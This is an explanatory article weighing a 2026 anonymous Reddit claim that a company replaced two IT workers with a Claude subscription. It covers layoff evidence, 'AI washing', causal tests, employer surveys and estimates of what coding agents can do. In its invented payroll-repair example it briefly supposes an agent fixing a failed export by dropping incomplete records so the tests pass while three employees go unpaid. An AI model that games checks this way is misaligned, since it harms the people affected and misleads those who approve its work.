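# The October 2026 Claim That a Company Replaced Two IT Workers With an Anthropic Subscription

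## What the Reddit user claimed and what can be checked

In October 2026, a user of Reddit, a discussion site where most people write under made-up names, said that their company had laid off both them and a lead developer, both long-time employees, and replaced the two roles with an Anthropic subscription. Anthropic is an American company that sells subscriptions to its AI model, Claude.

Only an outline of the account is available. It omits the employer, the country, the industry, how long either person had worked there and what the poster's own job was. It is also unclear which Anthropic plan the company had and who told the poster that Claude was the replacement. No news outlet is known to have confirmed any of it. The story could still be true, and nothing in it is outlandish for late 2026. But it comes from one unidentified person describing a decision that other people made, and some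 parts of it are much easier to check than others.

### Claude, coding agents and the two jobs

Anthropic is a San Francisco company founded in 2021. Its founders left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because they thought it was too commercial, according to *Anthropic's Next Big AI Hit Could Also Bruise Jobs* (Olson, 2026). Anthropic's AI models, called Claude, answer questions and write text and computer code. Individuals can subscribe, and companies can buy seats for several users. Companies can also connect their own software to Claude and pay by the amount of text it reads and writes. In January 2026, Olson singled out a version of Claude that could take actions on a computer and expected it to hurt some office workers. That ability is relevant to the claim because a person still has to carry out the answers of a chatbot that only answers questions.

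At least for software, a coding agent does the work. It is an AI system that reads files, writes code, runs commands and checks the results over many steps. For example, if a company's invoices show the wrong date, a user describes the fault in ordinary language. The agent searches for the code that prints dates, changes it and runs the tests. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message and tries again, then offers the change for approval. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent.

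Agents of this sort can produce a great deal of work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. The paper also reports that human attention had become the scarce resource, since even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic is an extreme case because it makes the product and has reorganized its work around it, but a small firm would also have difficulty reading everything its agents wrote.

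IT staff run a company's computers, accounts, networks and internal software. In an ordinary week they might set up a new employee's laptop, restore a deleted folder from a backup, deal with the internet provider and work out why nobody can log in. Much of this happens on a screen, where an AI agent could in principle do it. The rest includes physical work and tasks that require access to everyone's files, which companies are reluctant to grant.

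A lead developer is the programmer who makes the main technical decisions about a software system and is responsible for it. The job includes writing code (often a lot of it in a small company), reviewing other people's code, deciding what not to build, and responding when the system fails at night.

The "IT staff" in this story are two people, the poster and the lead developer. The account doesn't say whether anyone else worked in IT at the company, so it doesn't establish that Claude replaced the whole department. If there were other IT workers, they may now be doing much of the work.

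### Four claims in one sentence

The Reddit user made four claims: the company laid off both people, both roles ended, the company pays for Claude, and Claude is why the roles ended or now does their work. The user was in a good position to know only some of these.

The layoffs are the easiest part of the claim to check. The poster knows first-hand that their own job ended. As a close colleague, they would usually know a lot about the lead developer's departure too, but someone who seems to have been laid off may have accepted a payout to leave. Termination letters to both workers would confirm the layoffs, especially if the letters stated a reason, because a layoff ends a job for the employer's reasons, not because of anything the worker did. A final payslip would be weaker evidence because it would show when the job ended but not why.

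It is harder to tell whether the roles ended, because a company can give the same duties to a contractor or hire someone cheaper under a new title months later. On the day of the layoff, the poster could know only what a manager told them. A later job advertisement would be the best check, and there is some reason to expect one. *Replacing workers with AI?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported a forecast by the research firm Gartner that employers will rehire 30% of the employees they laid off because of AI by 2029, at a far higher cost.

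That is a forecast, and its date matters because a company that cut two jobs in the autumn of 2026 might not reverse the decision for a couple of years. An empty careers page this winter would therefore be poor evidence that the roles are gone for good. An advertisement for the same duties would be much better evidence that they aren't.

The poster could plausibly know that the company pays for Claude. People who work in IT often set up the accounts, and a lead developer may well have been using it. An invoice or the administrator's list of seats would confirm the payment. But this is the least informative of the poster's claims, because many companies pay for Claude. The tech newsletter TLDR's *Amazon 30k layoffs, Anthropic vs OpenAI, IP anonymization* (2025) reported that Anthropic had around 300,000 corporate customers in October 2025, and that they supplied about 80% of its revenue. A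 firm that dropped two employees because it had lost its biggest client could also be paying for Claude, and its invoice would look the same. The date of the first invoice would be more useful than the amount. If the company had been paying for a year before the layoffs, then the subscription was at first a tool for the two employees, and something else must have changed for it to become their replacement.

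The story is worth repeating because of its claim about Claude's role, but this is the part the poster had the least basis for knowing. The claim raises two questions that readers tend to treat as one: why the company cut the jobs, and who or what does the work now.

Employees normally know only what management chose to tell them about the reason for a layoff, and many guess at the rest. *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role* (isaacobannon, 2026), an article in the trade magazine CPA Practice Advisor, reported that just over half of laid-off workers believed AI had contributed to their job loss, and that most had never heard so from their employer. Those who suspected AI outnumbered those with direct confirmation by nine percentage points. A suspicion can be correct, but it is a different kind of evidence from a manager's email.

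IT workers understand the software better than executives do, but they may not be consulted about layoffs. McEachran (2026), in *Why IT leaders need to be involved in layoff decision-making*, writes that companies often overlook the people closest to where AI is in use when they decide on layoffs, although those people are better placed to judge what it can automate. So the poster may have known very well whether Claude could do the two jobs, but had little idea why the company thought it could.

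The natural record to ask for is a message from a manager saying that Claude would take over. It would establish the reason the company gave, which may differ from its real reason. Citing AI to cover for other motives is called AI washing. Budget papers from before the decision would be better evidence of the real motive, but a dismissed employee is unlikely to have them.

The poster can no longer see who does the work because they lost their login. The evidence would be inside the company: who has approved code changes since October, who answers requests for help, and how much the Claude account is used. Wilmers and colleagues' finding about attention suggests that the most useful question is who reads the code if agents now write it. If the company can name someone, that would reveal more about the replacement than invoices would.

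The first three claims can all be true while the last is false. A company may lay off two people and close both positions because sales were down, while continuing to pay for Claude. Since every part of the story must be true, the whole can't be more likely than its least likely part. Termination letters and an invoice from the commenter would have confirmed most of the story, but not that the company cut the jobs because of Claude.

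### Similar accounts

The nearest parallel is a Reddit post from July 2026, which is covered in a public monitor of harm involving AI run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *AI System Claude Fable 5 Leads to Mass Developer Layoffs*, the monitor's machine-written entry, reports that a mid-sized software company laid off over 90% of its developers because of gains from Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. According to the entry, eight developers remained, and executives said the AI could handle most tasks.

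If the eight people in the July post are less than a tenth of the original team, the team had more than 80 members and the company dismissed more than 72 of them. Those people are potential witnesses, with friends, professional profiles and reasons to be angry, yet the entry still describes the information as unverified and anonymous. With so many people involved, the lack of a named witness counts more heavily against the story. Two people can leave a company without anyone outside noticing, so the lack of corroboration hardly counts against the October claim. Its smaller scale makes it more believable than the July post but also harder to check.

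Another anonymous account describes a company where Claude does nearly all the production work but people have kept their jobs. In September 2026 an engineer calling himself voxium wrote on X about his new job at a big company, where Claude Code produced everything, including specifications, code, tests and the tickets that track bugs and their fixes. Willison (2026) reproduced the text in *A quote from voxium*, on his widely read programming blog. Voxium's colleagues were working 12 to 13 hours a day "just to press enter", and their managers wanted to know why they were so slow. This account is no better supported than the Reddit posts, and a big company is a poor guide to a small one. But a reader who accepts anonymous testimony that Claude does the work of two dismissed employees should accept this account too.

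Signed accounts give a reader more to check. In *How AI replaced me* (2026), Stephanie Uchino-Beach describes losing her job at an education technology company that laid off 40 people, about a fifth of its workforce, days before its busiest season. An hour after she was laid off, the chief executive held a seven-minute meeting for the whole company and read out a script announcing that the leaders were "ultimately replacing these roles with AI". She says Claude wrote the script.

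Compared with the four claims, her account of the layoffs and the reason given for them rests on far more than one person's word. She is a real person whom an editor could question, and 39 others lost their jobs in the same decision. By her figures about 160 people stayed on, and many of them presumably heard the chief executive give AI as the reason. Whether AI then did the work of the 40 people who were laid off is as uncertain as it is in the Reddit case, because she had left by then. *How AI replaced me* also never names the company, as Downes (2026) noticed in his commentary on it.

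Her piece is a personal essay, whereas a reporter could also ask the employer for its side. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), a signed report in TIME magazine, is an example of such reporting. It covers a San Francisco shop where Claude managed employees and dismissed one. Although the AI was the boss there and not the replacement, the shop is in a known city, and the journalist and magazine must publish a correction if the facts are wrong. Nobody has that obligation for the October post.

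### Why the posts spread and what their number is worth

Posts that Reddit users upvote reach more readers. Users vote for what interests them, and few can check whether a post is true. A story about loyal workers replaced by a cheap AI subscription is easy to retell and involves a clear injustice and a well-known brand. Many readers with office jobs have also already wondered whether the same could happen to them.

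News sites then pick up posts that were never very popular. The Daily Dot's *ServiceNow Employees Are Leaving Amid Layoffs and AI Push, Redditors Claim* (2026) was based on a post with 174 upvotes and 48 comments. The complaints in the site's own summary were about new executives, micromanagement and pointless tasks, but the headline featured AI prominently. Voxium's post spread in a similar way, from X to Willison's blog and then to a news article on the technology site TechSpot. More people read the story at each stage, which can easily make it seem that more people had vouched for it.

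Repeated coverage also makes any count of dismissals unreliable. On 24 July 2026, Hindustan Times' *'No warning. No feedback. No transparency'* (2026) covered a software engineer who said that an IT services firm had dismissed them after six months. Three days later, Hindustan Times' *Techie exposes remote work reality after losing job in 6 months* (2026) used almost the same quotes and was apparently about the same Reddit post. Someone counting headlines would record two dismissals when there was probably one.

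It happened again in September, and this time the link to AI was also misleading. Hindustan Times' *IT employee warns of job uncertainty after colleague is benched* (2026) and, three days later, *IT worker says colleague was benched after AI dependence* (2026) seem to be based on a single account. The poster described one colleague who had relied too heavily on AI, then performed badly and was benched, which in the Indian IT industry means staying on the payroll without a client project. A search for IT workers, AI and job insecurity would find both articles, and someone counting carelessly would record two workers displaced by AI.

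Even a tally without those mistakes would have a more basic problem, because nobody knows the total to compare it with. People who kept their jobs don't post about it. People who lost their jobs for dull reasons mostly don't either, and their posts would get little attention if they did. Ten viral stories in a month are consistent with either ten such layoffs worldwide or ten thousand.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by choosing companies first and then asking what happened there. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), Wilmers and two colleagues interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude, and heard about few layoffs but reduced hiring. Anthropic has an interest in that answer, and people still employed at a company may be the wrong ones to ask about those who left. Even so, Reddit posts would miss reduced hiring, because when a company decides not to advertise a job,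 the person who would have got it never finds out. If slower hiring is the main way AI reduces employment at these companies, stories of dismissal could be common online, and sincere, and still give a poor picture of AI's effect on jobs there.

### Anonymity and proof

Some workplace stories on Reddit are made up. In January 2026 an anonymous user who claimed to be a developer at a food-delivery company accused it of cheating its drivers, partly by scoring how desperate they were for work. The post drew tens of thousands of upvotes. Casey Newton, a journalist who writes the newsletter Platformer, asked the user for proof and received a long technical document and an image of an employee badge. Newton found that the badge image was AI-generated, which discredited the story.

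The hoax makes it harder to trust the records that would confirm the October claim. Ten years ago, a picture of a termination letter or an invoice posted under the story would have settled much of the question, but now anyone can make one in a minute. Such a document is useful evidence when an accountable person has traced it to its origin, for instance by calling the employer, or by speaking to the lead developer separately and checking whether the two accounts agree.

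One hoax doesn't show that most such posts are false, and honest people have good reasons to hide their names. Voxium hid his for fear of reprisal from his employer, according to TechSpot's *Engineer says Claude Code has made his job "soul-sucking"* (2026). Someone who has already lost the job still needs a reference, and may be waiting for a severance payment that depends on their silence. The next employer will also search for their name. IT workers could have even more reason for caution, since describing how a company runs its systems, and who no longer looks after them, is close to publishing a security weakness. A careful person would leave out the details missing from the October account, but so would a liar, so their absence doesn't help much in judging whether the account is true.

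The poster could still remain anonymous to the public by showing a journalist the letter, the manager's message and the lead developer's phone number, and having the journalist publish the story without names. The poster would have to trust the journalist, but this would probably be enough to establish the layoffs, the payment for Claude and the reason the company gave. Establishing who is doing the work now would also require someone still at the company to talk.

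## What it means to say that AI replaced a worker

Even if someone still at the company confirmed that both workers were gone and that the office now used Claude, whether Claude had replaced them would depend on what "replaced" means. People use the word for at least five situations, which differ in who does the work afterwards and why the company cut the jobs.

Substitution means that an AI system does the work the dismissed person did. For the lead developer, that would mean Claude making the technical decisions as well as writing the code. Somebody would still have to tell Claude what the company wants. If that takes the owner ten minutes a day, "substitution" is a fair description, but if it takes every afternoon, the owner has taken on part of the job. If the poster did ordinary IT support, substitution would mean an AI agent handling requests for help without a colleague's involvement.

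Absorption means that the remaining employees take over the work, with or without AI. A junior developer might direct a coding agent and approve the changes that the lead developer used to approve, while the office manager sets up laptops and asks Claude for help when one won't connect. Each seat on a subscription belongs to a named person, so if a company bought seats, its remaining employees probably absorbed at least some of the work. Even the July Reddit post in the OECD monitor partly fits, since the eight remaining developers presumably did what the AI couldn't.

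A company can also cut jobs because it expects AI to do the work later. Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?* reports that HP has said its AI projects will lead to as many as 6,000 job cuts by 2028. If the company in the Reddit story wrongly expected this, it would find out sooner for one role than for the other. Employees would notice within days if nobody could restore a file, but a well-built software system might run for months before it needed a decision that only the lead developer knew how to make. Until then, the company could believe that Claude had replaced its lead developer when nobody was doing the job.

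A company can cut jobs to pay for AI without the AI doing any of the dismissed workers' work. For example, it might abandon an old internal system, dismiss the two people who maintained it, and spend their salaries on AI usage charges for a new product. This is unlikely with an ordinary subscription, though. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 financial executives in the United States near the end of 2025. Among firms with fewer than 500 workers, the median expected spending on AI in 2026 was $12,500, which a company could find without dismissing two people. Heavy use of coding agents can cost far more.

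The fifth situation is AI washing, which means attributing job cuts to AI to hide another reason. Built In defines it more broadly, as blaming AI efficiencies that "don't yet exist or aren't fully implemented" for cuts made to save money. That definition could also cover a manager who sincerely but wrongly believes that Claude can run the servers. Such a manager is mistaken, but isn't misleading people the way a manager would be by making the same claim to avoid admitting that the company is short of money.

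All five situations could produce the same two documents: a letter in which the company writes that it ended the position because it is moving to AI tools, and an invoice from Anthropic for five seats. The seats might be for the person who gives Claude the dismissed workers' tasks, or for the colleagues who inherited those tasks. The company might have bought them for work it hopes to hand over to Claude next year. They might be part of the expense that money from the dismissed workers' salaries now covers, or the staff might have been using them all along to draft emails.

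### Would the jobs have ended without Claude?

A useful test of whether AI caused the job losses is to ask whether the two jobs would have ended when they did if the company could not have bought Claude or any rival product. If the test excluded only Claude, a company that would have bought another coding agent instead could say that Claude made no difference.

| Situation | Who does the work afterwards | Would the jobs have ended then without Claude? |
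|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Claude, with someone giving it tasks | No |
| Absorption | Colleagues, perhaps using Claude | No, if they could not have coped without it; otherwise yes |
| Cut in expectation of AI | Nobody yet, or colleagues for the time being | No |
| Cut to pay for AI | Colleagues, or nobody because the work stops | No |
| AI washing | Anyone, or nobody | Yes |

A company can therefore cut jobs because of Claude without Claude doing the work. It might also dismiss two people because it is short of money and then find that Claude does their work fairly well. In that case, the poster would be right that Claude now does the work but wrong about why the two people lost their jobs.

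AI can lead a company to cut jobs earlier than it otherwise would have. If the company would have closed both positions the following summer, but closed them in October because Claude was available, then the two workers lost several months' pay because of AI but would have lost their jobs without it.

The test is hardest to apply when several things happen at once. For example, a hypothetical firm sells software to a dozen customers. In October it loses its biggest client, which paid $300,000 a year. That same month, it buys a Claude subscription and dismisses two employees who together cost $280,000 a year. The manager tells them that Claude will take over their work.

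Whether AI replaced the two workers depends largely on what they were working on. If they spent nearly all their time on the departed client's software, their work ended when the client left. The firm would then have had no use for them and no money to pay them, and it would have dismissed them in October even if Claude had never existed. In that case the manager's explanation would be AI washing, even though the firm did buy Claude.

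Suppose instead that the two workers maintained the software that all the other customers use. That work still needs doing. Without Claude, the firm would have had to keep them and save the money elsewhere, perhaps by giving up its office or cutting the owner's pay. With Claude, one remaining developer can just about keep the software running. Losing the client forced the firm to save money, and Claude made it possible to do so by dismissing these two people. They would have kept their jobs if either factor had been absent, so both are causes.

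The answer can also differ between the two employees. Without Claude, the firm might have dismissed one and kept the lead developer, because someone had to understand the code. In that case, the claim that Claude replaced a worker would be true only of the lead developer.

The test fails when either of two events would have been enough to end the jobs. For example, the owner might decide in September to dismiss both people as soon as Claude is running, and then lose the client. Applied strictly, the test counts neither event as a cause, because the jobs would have ended without Claude and also without the loss of the client. In that case it is better to ask what the owner acted on, and the decision about Claude came first.

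A dismissed worker can answer some of this. The poster should know which customers or systems took up their week and whether there was still work to do on their last day.

Lawmakers face the same problem when they decide which layoffs an employer must report as caused by AI. An early version of a California bill covered jobs lost "in whole or primarily" because of AI, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Thomson Reuters (2026) reported that by June 2026 the wording was "caused in whole". The wording in a New York proposal is "in whole or in substantial part", according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). If the invented firm's remaining developer took over the work with Claude's help, the New York wording would probably cover the layoffs, but California's June wording would not, because the lost client was also a cause.

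### What employers say about their reasons

Falling revenue is a much more common reason for layoffs than AI. Allwork.Space reported that in Chief Executive magazine's 2025 survey of company finances, 59% of the companies that had reduced staff cited falling revenue. Cost-cutting came second and AI third. Chief Executive's *C-Suite Survey Finds AI Already Cutting Jobs At One-Third Of Companies* puts AI at 31% of companies. But only 21% of companies had cut frontline jobs, so the 31% may be a share of those that made cuts. If so, the top three reasons add up to more than 100%, and many companies must have given more than one, so the invented firm, which lost a client and opened a Claude account, would be fairly typical.

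In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 hiring managers, reported by the New Jersey business association NJBIA, 59% said they emphasize AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than money problems do. This is direct evidence of the temptation to engage in AI washing, but it doesn't show that these managers invented the AI explanation. A manager with two true reasons may emphasize the more flattering one.

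Investors are one such audience. AI-related shares have produced about 75% of the returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since ChatGPT's launch, according to the University of Sydney (2026), so a layoff presented as part of an AI strategy may sound better to them than plain cost-cutting. But it may not raise the share price. Mark Ma, a business professor, and his colleagues found that the average share-price return after such announcements was close to zero, as reported by Tangermann (2026) in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*. The manager of a small private company has no share price to worry about, but may still find it easier to tell an employee that technology has changed than that the company is in trouble.

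In March 2025, New York State's labor department added a checkbox to its layoff notices for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. More than 160 companies had filed notices by May 2026, none of them attributing layoffs to AI or automation, and there were still no notices citing AI in December, according to Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. The notices may miss layoffs that AI contributed to. According to the National Law Review article, employers may not know whether they have to answer, or whether the question is about a sole cause or a contributing one.

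Executives' answers about AI's effect on jobs depend heavily on how the question is worded. Tangermann also reports a National Bureau of Economic Research survey in which more than 90% of executives saw no effect of AI on their own firm's employment over three years. Baslandze and colleagues asked finance executives to describe in their own words which roles and responsibilities AI would replace. Half said none, 6% were unsure and 44% named at least some. Yet the companies that named some reported only modest declines in employment because of AI. An executive might reasonably say that AI replaced a responsibility if the company gave invoice entry to an AI system but kept the person who used to do it.

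Executives' forecasts make it plausible that many companies cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Of those whose organizations used AI, 14% said it had contributed to a fall in total staff over the past year. In the previous year's survey, 32% had expected such a fall, and in the 2026 survey, 39% expected one in the coming year. The 14% may include people whose companies cut jobs in the hope that AI would take over the work, so it does not measure how often AI actually replaced workers.

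Companies have often planned AI-related cuts before seeing results. In a worldwide KPMG survey in the summer of 2025, 35% of chief executives were planning cuts in some areas because of AI over the next two to five years. The following March, KPMG's US head said that most companies could not yet see a return on their AI spending, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). In a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, 80% of companies had reduced their workforce, but the cuts did not correlate with higher returns (Angelo, 2026). If most of these companies had found a cheap substitute for their employees, the cuts would probably have been linked to higher returns.

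A manager who has planned for Claude to take over a worker's job should be able to say which tasks it will do. A plan that doesn't specify the work it changes "looks a lot like plain cost cutting", according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The poster could check for such planning by recalling whether anyone at the company asked them to list their tasks or hand them over before they left.

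### Patreon's denial

Patreon, a site where fans pay artists and podcasters directly, laid off 93 people in July 2026, a fifth of its staff. In an email to employees, which 404 Media's *Patreon Lays Off 20 Percent of Its Workforce* reported he also shared with every creator on the site, chief executive Jack Conte wrote that the business was "healthy and strong", but that the company was flattening its organization, moving teams to its top priorities and changing its operations to adapt faster. The market had changed profoundly in six months, and Patreon needed lower costs, according to The Next Web's *Patreon cut 20% of its staff*.

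In a section of the email about AI, Conte wrote, "We are not making the above changes because we believe AI replaces humans," and added that the tools could not substitute for his colleagues' creativity and judgment. He also said that AI had transformed the tech industry, including how Patreon works and builds products, and that this "does have an impact on how we operate and organize". He had said on a podcast that Patreon had to embrace these tools or "be dead in three years".

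These statements are compatible. Conte denied substitution, but he did not say that Patreon would have kept the 93 people if AI tools didn't exist, which is the causal test. His email fits two explanations. If the roughly 370 remaining employees can build products faster with AI, and Patreon therefore needs fewer people, they have taken on the work of those laid off and AI is one cause of the layoffs. The layoffs could also have been mainly about money, since Patreon is trying to become what Conte calls a "media and community network", which will take time and funding.

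Patreon also had a reason to downplay AI. Its customers are creative people, and a week earlier it had begun blocking the programs that AI companies use to copy creators' work for training. Patreon and the education company that dismissed Stephanie Uchino-Beach may have done much the same thing, even though the education company told its staff that it was replacing roles with AI and Patreon told its staff that it wasn't.

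The software company monday.com went further than Patreon. Its management said that a cut of about 620 jobs was meant to suit the way AI is changing software companies, not to replace employees directly with AI or to save money. *Companies That Have Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026* (O'Sullivan, 2024), an article updated in July 2026, includes monday.com anyway. A count of the companies on such a list therefore combines several of the five situations.

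### Is AI mostly an excuse?

Anil Dash, a longtime technology writer, argues in *500,000 tech workers have been laid off since ChatGPT was released* (2026) that AI has not taken over the jobs of laid-off tech workers. In his view, executives had long wanted to get rid of expensive employees, and AI gave them an excuse. For example, he says recruiters who looked for candidates from underrepresented groups lost their jobs because their bosses stopped caring about hiring such candidates, not because ChatGPT took over their tasks. He also rejects the common explanation that tech companies had hired too many people, arguing that a large organization needs spare staff to start new projects.

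Some of the largest cuts of early 2026 support his argument. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's 14,000 layoffs and 1,700 at the chip-equipment maker ASML seemed to be about trimming bloat at growing companies, not directly about automation. The timing does too, since the half million layoffs he cites go back to late 2022, when AI could do much less of a developer's job.

However, Dash offers little evidence of what executives were thinking, and part of his own argument suggests that AI did contribute to the layoffs. He says that a major reason for AI's progress in writing code was to ensure that nobody would have to pay programmers so well again. If an executive has wanted to dismiss programmers for years but can do it only once a coding agent exists, AI is a cause of the layoffs, however bad the motive. His defense of spare staff also applies only to large organizations. He writes that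 in a small team, people with nothing to do are the height of waste.

The main reply to Dash is that he was writing in January 2026 and coding agents improved greatly during the year, so an explanation that was false for one company in 2023 could be true for another in October 2026. The survey evidence may be out of date too, because Baslandze and colleagues collected their answers in late 2025, and the executives who saw no effect on employment were looking back over three years. There are signs of change since then. Giella reported that Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoff announcements, said in December 2026 that consumer-goods makers and insurers, as well as tech companies, were now citing AI and tying it to long-term plans for how the work gets done.

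This reply makes substitution and absorption more plausible for the October layoffs, but better agents also make AI a more convincing excuse. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the share of large organizations using AI agents widely rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while among those with less than $1 billion in revenue it stayed at 22%. If the poster's employer is one of these smaller companies, it would have been unusual for it to rely on agents in June, though it had four more months to start before the layoffs.

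## How much of the two jobs Claude can do

If the company was using agents by October, Claude could probably have done most of the programming and much of the IT work that happens on a screen. It could not have taken over either job completely, because someone still has to decide what the company needs, give Claude access to the company's systems and deal with changes that go wrong. One capable colleague could handle those tasks for a small company whose software rarely changes, so the claim is easier to believe if a remaining employee took over the work with Claude's help than if Claude replaced both workers alone.

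### The tasks in each job

The table gives rough estimates for late 2026, assuming Claude has the access it needs. "Alone" means Claude can usually finish the task once someone asks. "Supervised" means a person should check the result before it takes effect. Since the poster's job is unknown, the IT rows describe ordinary work at a small company.

| Job | Task | Claude | What a person still does |
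|---|---|---|---|
| Lead developer | Writing code | Alone, if the request is clear | Describes the change |
| Lead developer | Reviewing code | Supervised | Reads the risky changes |
| Lead developer | Choosing designs | Supervised | Picks the option that suits the company's plans |
| Lead developer | Finding faults | Often alone | Supplies facts that nobody wrote down |
| Lead developer | Settling requirements | Supervised | Decides between colleagues who want different things |
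| Lead developer | Answering for releases | No | Approves the release and deals with any harm |
| IT worker | User support | Alone for routine questions | Helps people who can't get online or can't describe the problem |
| IT worker | Accounts and permissions | Supervised | Confirms who is asking and what they may see |
| IT worker | Updates | Supervised | Picks a safe time and checks that vital programs still work |
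| IT worker | Backups | Supervised | Tests a restored copy and keeps another out of Claude's reach |
| IT worker | Hardware | No, beyond giving instructions | Replaces the broken part |
| IT worker | Suppliers | Supervised | Agrees to contracts and payments |
| IT worker | Emergencies | Supervised | Takes charge, especially if the internet connection is down and Claude with it |

The split between writing code and choosing designs matches how people already use Claude Code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to classify about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

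The same study comes closest to giving evidence on IT work. The share of sessions spent operating software, which includes configuring, running and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21% over the seven months. People evidently find Claude useful for this, but the figure doesn't measure how often Claude could have done the work without them.

Code review stays in the supervised group because of experiments at Anthropic and the software company Linear, where agents automatically fix bugs and tidy up old code. Gergely writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that this works better than anyone might have expected a short time ago, but that the companies still can't add the agents' code to their products without reviewing it.

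Adding up the rows would make both jobs look more replaceable than they are. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's researchers found that language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but in practice affected only 33%. Even the tasks that models could speed up may still need a person to do them.

### Repairing a payroll export

An invented example shows how the tasks fit together. A company with 120 employees pays wages on the last Friday of the month. On Thursday morning the payroll clerk uploads the payment file that the company's own software produces, and the bank rejects it. The clerk writes to IT to say that the export is broken.

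The message leaves out the most important fact, that the bank needs a correct file by four o'clock. Claude can ask about the deadline if someone has set it up to receive these messages. An IT worker with ten years at the company would know about the deadline without asking, because it's the last Thursday of the month.

Claude then needs the code, the record of the failed export and the payroll data, which includes everyone's salary and bank details. Somebody has to decide whether Claude may read them and, if so, create a read-only account for it. Long tenure helps here too, because the IT worker knows that the old shared payroll password also opens the personnel files and that another server has a safe test copy of the data.

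Within minutes, Claude finds that three employee records lack the branch code the bank requires. The quickest fix would be to leave incomplete records out of the file. The bank would accept the file and the existing tests would pass, but three people would not get paid. A good agent may well notice this and ask what to do, but the answer isn't in the codebase. The three people work at a new branch that has no branch code yet, and finance wants to pay them under the head office's code until it does. The lead developer knows this from a meeting and remembers the same problem from the last time a branch opened.

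Once Claude has that fact, it can make the repair alone. It changes the code, adds a test for blank branch codes, and runs the export on six months of old data to check whether those files come out unchanged. It would probably finish before the lead developer had found the right part of the program. The developer's years at the company add little at this point, unless the old data lacks a special case, such as a bonus file that the company produces only in December.

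Someone must then approve the change. The clerk can't read the code but can check that the new file contains 120 people and that the total is close to last month's, which would catch the missing three. A developer who had maintained the system for years would probably also ask what happens next month, when the new branch gets its own code, but the clerk probably wouldn't.

Uploading the repaired file sends money, so it could pay some people twice if the bank kept part of the first file. An experienced employee may remember to cancel the first batch and know whom to call. Claude can draft the message, but the bank will want to speak to someone with authority over the account.

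If the wages are still wrong on Friday, the employees will complain to their employer, not to Anthropic. The lead developer would have had to explain the mistake before the layoffs, but now whoever approved the change has to, possibly a clerk who wasn't able to judge it.

Claude does nearly all the technical work in this example, and the people involved might spend an hour on it. If nobody there knows about the new branch, the company could spend the day on the phone or underpay three people.

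Companies can write such knowledge down for Claude. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that the number of written standing instructions for agents at Anthropic rose from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year. If the poster's employer had its two employees do this before they left, it would need their experience less now. But people rarely know in advance which facts will matter. According to Gergely, when Meta moved key engineers to labeling data for AI training, their old teams lost critical knowledge even though the engineers still worked at the company, whereas dismissed employees may not respond to questions.

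### How long a task an agent can finish

The payroll repair is a short task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures agents' performance on longer ones. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and has agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's "50% time horizon" is the length of task, measured in the time a person needs, at which it has a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent runs. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

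AI models improved quickly in 2026. In January, the best model METR had measured had a time horizon of about five hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

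The exact numbers are uncertain, because few tasks are that long and some of the human times are guesses. Even for Opus 4.6, the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that systematic errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour estimate could mean anything from about 17 to 92 hours. But the rate of improvement changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

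Even 17 hours is longer than many of the changes a small company asks for would take, so the length of the work is no longer a good reason to think Claude couldn't do a lead developer's programming. There are better reasons for doubt. METR says its human times are like those of a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the system. A lead developer who has worked on the same code for years might do a newcomer's week of work much faster. The tasks also have clearer instructions than most jobs, and results that a computer can check.

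An even chance of success is also not much use to a company that can't tell whether the work succeeded. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore have helped with only some of the failures, and somebody would have had to recognize them first.

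*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that among software tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. If the small jobs that fill an IT worker's day are similar, a three-minute password problem could be about as hard for Claude as a half-hour one, and having the right access and information would matter more than the length of the task.

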